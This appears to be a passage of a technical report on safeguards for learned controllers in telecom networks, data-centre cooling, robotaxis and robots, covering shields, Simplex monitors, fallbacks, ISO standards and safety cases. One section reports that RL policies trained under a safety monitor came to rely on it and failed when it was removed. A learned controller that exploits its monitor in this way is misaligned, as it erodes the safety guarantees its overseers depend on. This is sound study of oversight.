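Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* reports that when the company used RL outside simulation, one operator's downlink throughput (the speed at which users receive data) rose by 12% and another's cells transmitted with 20% less power. In both cases, engineers first trained the policies in simulators. The article also describes a shield that relies on a rule-based controller already proven in the field, an idea that also underlies Aumayr and colleagues' work.

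Ericsson's product for antenna tilt is an RL application called RET Cell Shaper. In its product directory, the company reports 11% more downlink throughput and 7% less congestion in a highly congested cluster of cells. Ericsson's *Remote Electrical Tilt*, which describes the antenna hardware, gives the same figures as "up to" 11% and 7%, so they are probably best cases. Neither description identifies the controller used for comparison.

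The directory marks the application "Closed loop: No", which suggests that it runs in advisory mode. But according to the same entry, it automates the whole process, including "tilt proposal and actuation", and according to the hardware description, it adjusts tilt automatically. Both could be true if the software sends changes to the antennas only after a person approves them, but Ericsson doesn't explain the label.

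The directory's labels may also not reflect what operators do. Ericsson gives the same "no" to a sister product, AAS Cell Shaper, which uses RL to electronically adjust the tilt and width of a more advanced antenna's beam. It also marks that product as not ready for trial, although Verizon has already used it in the field. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*, downlink throughput rose by up to 8.9%. The two companies have not disclosed where or for how long they ran it, or what the baseline was, so outsiders can't tell how it would perform in an ordinary cell.

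Verizon and Ericsson announced a national roll-out of the platform for such applications in November 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller*, the first deployments are expected before the end of the year.

Operators already let software change their networks in other ways. RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) describes an outside developer's application running on AT&T's network. Such applications typically act over minutes to hours. Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network* (2026) reports that Verizon's closed-loop systems have carried out more than 70 million network configurations. Blackman's *Where the agentic world kicks in* (2026) explains that Verizon now wants AI to reason and act across its network while the company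 keeps control of the goals and limits. None of these accounts shows that a learned policy changes antenna tilt on a live network without human approval.

### Google's cooling systems: from advice to direct control

Google's data centres are a clearer example of a learned controller moving from advisory mode to closed-loop operation. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for staff to apply. Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned from it, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether the system could make similar savings without the manual work.

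In the version that followed, the AI controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system picks the settings with the lowest predicted use that also satisfy its safety limits. That makes 288 decisions a day, far more than staff could review carefully, so Google had to replace their review with other safeguards. Gamble and Gao list eight:

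- The system discards actions when it has low confidence in them.
- It checks each action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local controller checks it again against its own.
- The cloud system and the physical equipment stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches for breaches of the limits.
- If a breach occurs, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
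- Such switches happen smoothly, to avoid sudden changes.
- The old rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings for the sake of safety and reliability. This is direct evidence of a firm giving up some performance for more predictable behaviour, though Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

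Even within those limits, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google compared the data centres with their own past performance, so the figures may include the effects of other changes, such as different weather or newer equipment.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). With Trane, a building controls supplier, they tested a similar controller at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. One method was to alternate the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one daily, so that both faced similar weather and each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but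 the buildings differ too much for the gap to show that Google's figure was inflated.

The learned controller considered 100,000 possible actions at a time. It discarded any whose predicted effects came too close to a limit:

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

Suppose the limit on water temperature is 8°C, and the controller predicts 7.5°C with an uncertainty of 0.4°C. The action passes with α = 1, at 7.9°C, but fails with α = 2, at 8.3°C. Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the controller's own settings, but limits on the results held only if the predictions were right. They therefore tolerated small breaches and sometimes adjusted the system by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, in real buildings, the learned controller met the comfort limits about as often as the old one. By the Ericsson researchers' standard, it was therefore roughly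 as safe as its baseline.

The survey counts Trane's buildings as a confirmed use of RL but not Google's data centres, because it found no public first-hand source showing that Google used RL instead of predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Whether Google used RL or predictive control, its controller is a learned one because its behaviour comes from training.

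### Untested baselines and local harm

A baseline is a safe reference only where people have seen it work. An operator may have years of good results from its tilt rules on ordinary days but none from the opening of a new stadium. A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline then means little, because nobody knows how well the baseline will do. Learning from logs doesn't solve this, because the method returns to the baseline where data are scarce, and in a rare situation the baseline's own record is just as thin. Aumayr and colleagues recognise that a baseline may be safe only in part of a network. Their design allows for several baselines, each covering a different area, but someone still has to know where each one can be trusted.

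An average can also hide local harm. Suppose a new policy improves the reward by 0.02 in 20 cells and worsens it by 0.30 in one. The total rises by 0.10, so the policy passes, but people in one neighbourhood may lose their signal. In Vannella and colleagues' results, for example, the rule-based baseline beat the half-trained RL policy on average but did worse in its worst cell. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Structured Error Analysis* warns that the parts of a network where a model is weakest usually have the least training data and matter most to operations.

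A policy can also improve one cell while degrading its neighbours. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2023) addresses this by including neighbouring cells in both the observations and the reward. Its policy learned in a simulator and then made small changes to a test network. It did significantly better than a similar policy that left the neighbours out.

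An operator could instead require the new policy to be no worse in any single cell, much as Waymo requires its software to match the model driver in every group of scenarios. If each of 21 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 66% chance that at least one cell will look worse even when the two controllers are equally good. The operator would therefore need far longer trials to tell real harm from noise.

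A new policy could pass even a cell-by-cell comparison while leaving a cell as bad as it was under the old policy. In Vannella and colleagues' simulation, a policy could pass with a score of −0.626 in the baseline's worst cell, although the best policy averaged about −0.295 or higher in every cell. Google's operators avoid this problem by setting limits that don't depend on how the old rules performed, but this works only if they know what the limits should be.

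## Monitors that switch to a fallback controller

Google's cooling system switches to a neutral state when a monitor detects a breach of its limits. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Such a monitor usually hands control to the fallback controller for a while, whereas a shield corrects single actions.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The University of Illinois teaching slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's, show a complex high-performance controller, a simple fallback, and a safety check that switches between them. Engineers leave the complex controller unproven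 and concentrate on proving the check, the switch and the fallback.

Suppose, for example, that a firm has a very fast sorting program that nobody fully understands. A few lines of code check that each list it returns is in order and has the same items as the original. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow but proven method sorts the original list, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

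In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's paper, Foo writes that reliability depends less on having several different programs than on having one simple, reliable core. Relying on such a core avoids the problem Butler and Finelli found with voting, which works only if the programs fail independently.

### Switching in time

A controller's action takes effect at once, unlike a sorted list, which the firm can check before using. By the time something looks wrong it may be too late, so the monitor has to switch while the fallback controller can still recover.

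Suppose a driverless tractor is heading for a ditch at 4 m/s, and its fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 metres to stop once braking begins. If the monitor checks twice a second and the brakes take another half-second to respond, the tractor may travel another 4 metres before it starts to slow down. The threshold for switching to the fallback must therefore be at least 8 metres from the ditch. With a 6-metre threshold, the tractor can end up in the ditch even if the monitor correctly detects the danger.

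*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal condition for letting the learned controller act. The monitor allows an action only if it leads to a recoverable state, meaning a state from which the fallback keeps every later state within the safety limits.

In one test, a simulated pendulum must stay within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The monitor simulates the policy's proposed action for one step of 0.05 seconds, then simulates the fallback for up to 100 more steps. If the pendulum passes the one-radian limit at any point in the monitor's simulation, the fallback takes over. The fallback is a single formula that sets the restoring force in proportion to the angle, up to a maximum.

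Simulating ahead at every step takes a lot of computation. Engineers can make the check faster by working out the set of recoverable states in advance, but Hamilton and colleagues note that it is hard to define this set without being overly cautious. Both methods rely on a model of the machine, which is also the main weakness of shields.

### Channel prediction in mobile networks

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, includes a fallback in its rules for learned models in 5G. One of these models predicts the radio channel, meaning how distance, walls and movement alter the signal between a base station and a phone. The base station needs this information to aim its signal with many antennas. Phones typically report it every 40 to 160 milliseconds, according to the survey *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025). If the phone is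 moving, a report may be out of date long before the next one arrives, so the model predicts the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead. The base station acts on these predictions, although the model itself isn't a controller.

To check the model, the phone later measures the channel it had predicted. Each channel corresponds to a best set of antenna weights, which engineers write as a vector. If p is the predicted vector and m the measured one, the similarity score (squared generalised cosine similarity, or SGCS) is

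SGCS = |pᴴm|² / (‖p‖² ‖m‖²)

where pᴴm is the inner product of the two vectors. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors 20 degrees apart score 0.88.

Huang and colleagues list three ways to use this score. The phone can calculate the score and raise a one-bit flag after N consecutive scores fall below a threshold. It can send both the prediction and the measurement for the base station to compare, which uses the most radio capacity. Or it can send just the score, for example in eight bits. The network can then update the model, return to an earlier version, or go back to conventional reports.

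3GPP's standard *38.300 v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, differs from this account. Under the standard, the phone sends either measurements or calculated scores, and the base station decides what to do. The clauses on monitoring contain no one-bit flag or rule about N low scores. Huang and colleagues also write that the model can run on either the phone or the base station, but 3GPP supports channel prediction only on the phone.

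3GPP's *Topic summary for R19 AI for air interface* (2025), which collects companies' contributions to a meeting that October, describes two four-bit scores that the phone sends. One compares the prediction with the measured channel. The other compares the last channel measured before the prediction with that same measured channel, which shows how well the network would do without the model. The document includes a rule about repeated low scores, but only as a proposal from Apple. A base station can still count low scores before it acts, but this seems to be up to its manufacturer.

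The phone has little control over the fallback. When reports are periodic, the phone activates the model itself after reporting to the base station that the model is suitable for current conditions. If the model later becomes unsuitable, 3GPP does not allow the phone to deactivate it. The phone has to report this to the base station, which should then do so.

The second score matters because conditions that make the model fail may make the conventional method fail too. The phone maker vivo submitted results to the October meeting in which the model scored 0.993 when the channel changed slowly (a Doppler spread of 20 Hz), 0.902 at 50 Hz and 0.298 at 100 Hz. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, 20 Hz corresponds roughly to the speed of a brisk walk and 100 Hz to that of a city bus. A score of 0.298 is poor, but switching helps only if the last measurement would score higher. Qualcomm warned against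 relying on the ratio of the two scores alone. Scores of 0.10 and 0.04 give a ratio of 2.5, although both methods are nearly useless. Huang and colleagues add that a weak signal can lower the score while the model is working properly.

The monitor is also less trustworthy than Simplex requires, because the phone scores its own model. Ericsson and Qualcomm told the meeting that test equipment cannot verify the scores a phone reports. Apple proposed studying whether the equipment could recalculate them by simulating known channels. According to Ericsson, monitoring is optional even on phones that support the prediction feature. These weaknesses are much less serious in a phone than they would be in a car, because a late switch mostly means a slower connection, and conventional reporting can resume regardless of what the model did before.

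### False alarms and delay

Waiting for several low scores in a row reduces false alarms but delays the switch. If 5% of checks on a healthy model score low, and the checks are independent, the probability that any given three all score low is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. However, a monitor that waits for three low scores needs at least three checks to detect a real failure, and it may need more because a broken model can get a good score by luck. The last column of this table assumes that a broken model scores low on 80% of checks.

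| Low scores needed in a row | Chance that any such set of checks is a false alarm | Average checks before a false alarm | Average checks to catch a broken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 420 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 8,420 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 168,420 | 7.2 |

With one check a second, N = 3 gives a false alarm about every 2.3 hours, and N = 4 gives one about every two days. The extra delay of 2.4 seconds is probably worth it for a phone. The tractor travels 2 metres in the half second each additional check takes, so requiring three alarms in a row would move the switching point from 8 metres to at least 12.

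Low scores are unlikely to be independent, though, since a phone in a lift, for example, may have a weak signal for a minute. If half of all low scores are followed by another, the probability of three low scores in a row is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%, which is a hundred times the figure for independent scores.

A monitor can also switch constantly between the model and the fallback. If the threshold is 0.80 and the score hovers between 0.79 and 0.81, the network may keep turning the model off and on. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for turning the model back on than for keeping it on. For example, the network might turn the model off below 0.75 and on again only above 0.85. Apple's proposal also used hysteresis, clearing the alarm only after sustained good results. In a physical machine, constant switching can itself be dangerous, because alternating between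 two controllers that are each stable can make the machine unstable.

### Policies that come to rely on the monitor

A learned controller can also adapt to its monitor. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with and without run-time assurance, on the pendulum and on docking one spacecraft with another. The docking craft starts 100 to 150 metres away and has to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. The team tested every policy with the monitor on and off. These are the docking results for PPO policies with a Simplex monitor that simulates ahead:

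| Task and training | Success with monitor | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

In the first row, the monitor had probably done the braking during training, so many policies never learned to slow down. Penalising interventions made this reliance less likely but did not eliminate it. Reliance also depended heavily on chance, as it varied between policies whose training differed only in the random seed. On the pendulum, every policy in the comparison succeeded with or without the monitor.

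When policies were tested with the monitor off, those that performed well most consistently had been trained without a monitor and with a penalty for breaking the safety rules. Training without a monitor is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. If training must also be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalising the policy when the monitor intervenes.

Brorholt and colleagues found that policies did better when trained with a shield, but they kept the shield on during the tests, so their result doesn't contradict this one. A firm that always runs the monitor can accept a policy that relies on it to some extent, but a fault in the monitor then does more damage, because the policy may never have learned to behave safely by itself.

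Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe RL and found that in some of them, the proposed method had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning than the methods it was compared with. With fair comparisons, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Their own results come from three simulated tasks, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other machines.

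### Deciding when to use the fallback from the start

Engineers can also use the fallback to avoid deploying a doubtful policy in the first place. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, stress-test a trained policy in simulation and predict its risk of failure. They then add a safety margin, which they calculate from how far such predictions underestimated the risk for about 500 other policies. With a limit of 5%, the rule is

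deploy if predicted risk + margin ≤ 5%

reject if predicted risk > 5%

abstain otherwise

If the margin is 2%, a policy with a predicted risk of 1% passes. One with a predicted risk of 4% gets no verdict, and a conventional controller runs the plant instead.

The team tested this on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. Of the policies the method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. It approved or rejected 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Abstaining accounts for much of the benefit, since unsafe approvals rose to 16.4% without that option.

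The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the result, allowing up to a 10% chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved. If the method approved only half of all policies, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe under the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that engineers have described the operating conditions correctly. When the conditions differed from the description by 30%, unsafe approvals reached 19.4%, though regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%.

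The fallback isn't proven either, though Simplex would require it to be. It is a stricter version of robust model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead while allowing for errors in its model. By the team's own measure, ordinary robust model predictive control had an unsafe rate of 11.2%, worse than the approved policies. A plant operator may still prefer the fallback because engineers understand how it works, but switching to it would not necessarily make the plant safer.

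### The San Francisco power cut

A fallback that works for one machine can fail when many need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car may send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and it stays where it is until the worker answers.

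Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator in a filing that the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours, but that at about 5 pm requests rose far above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), San Francisco's mayor recalled phoning the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

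Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and it counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or almost two per car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, overstated the number of cars involved when it wrote after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

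In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move, and declines to speculate about other effects on the crews' work. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The backlog is a plausible explanation, since one can form quickly. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 20 workers each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 40 a minute in total. If 800 cars run into problems independently, requests might average 10 a minute, and the workers easily keep up. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars also block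 other cars, which can create new requests.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for the state that an automated car falls back to. On this view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not pause may not count as having reached a safe state.

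A fleet can also stop without a power cut. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) puts the number at at least 100. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops that stranded some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries.

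Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in help requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. A Waymo director told the hearing that the cars then need not ask for help at dark signals (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check and relies more on the learned driver. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the driver can cope, though Waymo's account doesn't separate crossings the cars made alone from those a remote worker confirmed.

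## Certified limits on robots

Unlike a robotaxi, which can block a fire engine when it stops, a factory robot bolted to the floor can almost always stop where it is without creating a new danger. Engineers take advantage of this by adding safety-rated hardware and software, separate from the ordinary controller, to enforce limits on the robot's speed, force, workspace and distance to people. If a learned policy commands 2 m/s in a zone with a limit of 0.25 m/s, the safety system slows or stops the arm. As with a shield, engineers can retrain the policy without weakening the protection, so nobody has to certify the policy.

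The main rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which had its first major revision since 2011 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the robot application (the robot with its gripper, task and workpieces) and the robot cell (the application plus whatever protects people from it). Nelson Shea, who oversees compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a cell does not need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can also protect people. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with just a few in the old one.

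### Performance levels

Each safety function has a required "performance level", which concerns how dependably the function works and has nothing to do with how well the robot does its job. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, defines five levels from a to e by the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would stop the function from working when someone needs it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels in Part 2:

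| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c | fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop, triggered by a device such as a scanner | d | fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed, at most 0.25 m/s | d | fewer than 1 |

The 2011 edition required level d in every case. Designers can now depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are a separate class and usually need only level b, which means fewer than 10 dangerous failures per million hours.

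By the 3/p rule, showing level d through operation alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the components' failure rates, the backup channels and the share of faults that self-checks catch. This method works for relays and simple safety processors but not for a neural network's mistakes, because the network can give a wrong answer even when no component has failed.

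### The protective distance

One way to protect people without a fence is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula for the minimum distance from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. ISO has since moved the content of that specification into Part 2. The formula is

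S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when nobody measures it. The robot is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and travels 0.15 metres while braking. Then

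S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S_s = 0.15 m

The total is 0.89 metres before the allowances for reach and measurement error. Most of it comes from the person's movement, but a slower robot needs much less distance because it stops sooner. With the same reaction time and braking force, the total falls to 0.49 metres at 0.5 m/s and rises to 1.92 metres at 2 m/s.

The formula uses the robot's speed and stopping ability and an assumed speed for the person, but makes no assumption about what the policy will do next. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, so 0.89 metres would be too little. The specification also allows the system to recalculate the distance continuously from measured speeds.

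These distances reduce productivity, partly because ordinary sensors cannot tell a person from a machine. A robot slows down for a passing driverless cart as it would for a worker. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to recognise people and keeping a shorter distance from everything else. Their cameras could detect a person up to four metres away, but clothing and protective equipment weaken the heat signal. A system that mistook a well-covered worker for a cart would keep too short a distance, so recognising people would become a safety function.

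### When contact is allowed

For robots that are allowed to touch people gently, Part 2 limits both force and pressure. Force matters most when a broad or padded surface hits someone, and pressure matters most for sharp edges. Part 2 also distinguishes between clamping a hand and pushing an arm that can move away.

An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver, so engineers have to assess the whole application and can't rely on the robot's certificate alone. This also limits how much freedom they can give a learned policy, because if the policy may pick up anything it finds, nobody knows in advance which edges to test.

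### Damage and failed tasks

All these limits exist to prevent injury, so a policy can stay within them and still put the wrong part in every box. A force too weak to hurt a hand can also crush a carton of eggs. Himmelsbach and colleagues argue for shorter distances from carts because hitting one carries only a financial risk, but the factory's owner may be worried about that risk.

The limits can also make a poor policy more expensive. A policy that often moves the robot too fast or too close to people will trigger repeated protective stops, which prevent injuries but also halt the production line. A firm therefore needs separate evidence that the robot will do its job.

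### Testing in open-source robot software

Many developers seem to collect little such evidence, even for conventional controllers. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers from 141 public GitHub projects that used ROS, the most popular software framework for robots. Most followed standard designs, for which control theory can guarantee properties such as stability.

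The team found some sign of testing in 90 projects (64%), but it counted even a simulator configuration file as a sign. Only 18% had automated tests of the code, and these mostly checked basics, such as whether the program loaded its settings. None tested how a controller behaved over time. Only one project had predefined scenarios, which were three paths for the robot to follow, with no criterion for passing.

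The theoretical guarantees usually assume that the controller acts continuously or at regular intervals, but a busy computer can run late. Of the 21 controllers that plan ahead by repeated optimisation, only one had an explicit limit on its computing time. In the distance example, reacting in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 would add 0.26 metres, which is a good reason to run safety functions on separate hardware with guaranteed timing.

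Developers in the public projects studied relied on guarantees from control theory without checking that their own code preserved them. Public projects may be less careful than commercial ones, and trials on a real robot are often not recorded in the code. Only one of the 184 controllers used RL, so the study mainly covers the kind of controller that a learned one would replace.

### Spot

Boston Dynamics tests far more thoroughly. Its four-legged robot Spot inspects factories and other industrial sites, and a learned policy has helped it walk since release 4.0 in 2024. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the change. The old software ran dozens of model-based controllers at once, each with a different plan for the next steps, and a hand-written scoring rule picked the best one. Spot fell on average only once in hundreds of hours, but changing the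 rule to fix one kind of fall risked causing others.

In the new version, an RL policy handles the part of the strategy that is hard to program, and a model-based controller handles the part it already did well. The company trained the policy in over a million simulations with varied stairs, ground and friction, and rewarded it for following commands without falling or bumping into things.

Before releasing a policy that did better on average in simulation, Boston Dynamics checked that it improved performance in the intended scenarios and did no worse in hundreds of others. The company then ran the policy on a fleet of test robots that together operate for more than 2,000 hours a week, indoors and outdoors. When a robot fell and engineers could reproduce the fall in simulation, they added it to the training or test scenarios. Customers got the policy after thousands of hours of such runs.

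Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery ground, in both its own fleet and its customers'. It gives no new figure for the time between falls, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement is. The company should be able to measure it quickly. If Spot fell once every 300 hours with the old software, the test fleet would have about seven falls a week, and four weeks of testing each version would probably be enough to detect a halving of the fall rate. Carmakers cannot measure changes in road deaths this quickly because deaths are far too rare.

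*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a policy that runs on the same hardware at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of the standard controller. At three times the speed, a robot needs nine times the distance to stop with the same braking force, so a faster policy would be harder to use near people.

Spot's higher-level decisions also increasingly depend on learning. According to eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* (2026), the two companies have added a Google model that interprets the robot's surroundings, so it no longer relies only on pre-programmed scripts. Boston Dynamics' *A New Perspective for Facilities Inspection*, on release 5.1, calls Spot's built-in dances "safe and reliable" but still gives operators the traditional advice to keep people at a safe distance.

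### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A factory arm has brakes that hold it still without power, but a robot that balances on legs needs power and a working controller to stay upright, so the usual last resort, cutting the power, can make it fall on someone. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples, its head can land about 1.7 metres away, nearly twice the distance in the earlier example.

Agility Robotics first relied on a remote emergency stop for its warehouse humanoid, Digit, and then added a safety controller outside the robot, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. If communication with that controller failed, Digit fell over, which created a new hazard. Agility then put a safety controller on board, whose safety functions are level d according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

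Digit also gained a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting power to the motors. This makes a fall less likely, but the walking software must keep the robot balanced during the stop. A level d rating for the stop command does not show that the software will do this. If the software is a learned policy, the safety of the stop depends on that policy, even though certified limits were supposed to work without relying on it.

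Every Digit humanoid that Agility put in the field before the fifth generation worked behind barriers. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to notice people nearby, and that it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The article also calls legged humanoids less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and a greater safety risk near people.

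With Digit 5, a learned component becomes part of the safety system, which may not protect a person if the AI fails to detect them. Agility wants developers to measure how often such models fail, find out why, and keep monitoring them after deployment. Its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the 3/p rule would only establish a rate below about 46 per million hours, far above the limit of 1 for level d. Most of those hours presumably also came from older robot models working behind barriers.

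### The standard for balancing robots

ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around and has to balance. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO notes that the rules for driverless trucks exclude such robots and that those for service robots do not apply in industry. The engineering association IEEE (2025) likewise found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

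The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is due around mid-2028. By June 2026 the committee was reviewing a draft. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so humanoids in shops or homes will need other rules. A second part will cover integrating the robots into specific applications.

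In August 2026 China's industry ministry put forward a plan to draw up a hundred or more standards for humanoids by 2028, which Xinhua reported in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On December 2 the ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety (Zhou and Zhang, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The ministry is still consulting on whether to start developing these nine, so manufacturers do not yet have mandatory limits to design for.

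## Safety cases, audits and vehicle approval

Engineers can certify limits on a factory robot because a few quantities, such as speed, force and distance, determine most of the physical harm it can do. No short list of quantities determines the harm a car can do in city traffic. Developers of self-driving cars therefore combine scenario tests, road miles and other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

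### Claims, arguments and evidence

The author of a safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines between wards. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will almost never block a fire door |
| Argument | It does not stop within a metre of any fire door on its map |
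| Evidence | It passed fire doors 3,000 times without stopping at one |
| Objection | Builders have since added two fire doors on the third floor, and the map does not show them |

By the 3/p rule, the 3,000 passes show with 95% confidence that the robot stops at a mapped door less than once in 1,000 passes. The objection defeats the argument even if this is correct, because nothing keeps the robot from stopping at a door missing from its map. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The hospital could answer it by updating the map and testing again, or by narrowing the operating domain to keep the robot off the third floor.

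*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo structures its safety case. The broadest claim in the case is the "absence of unreasonable risk", where a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context. Standards for car safety separate the acceptance criterion, which describes a tolerable level of risk, from the validation target, a value that helps to show that a system meets the criterion. For the hospital robot, the criterion might be that fire doors stay usable, and the target might be fewer than one stop in 1,000 passes. If the target were one in 10,000, the same evidence would not be enough, so it matters who sets the target and when.

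### Waymo's twelve criteria

In their 2025 paper on approving a release, Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering checks | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
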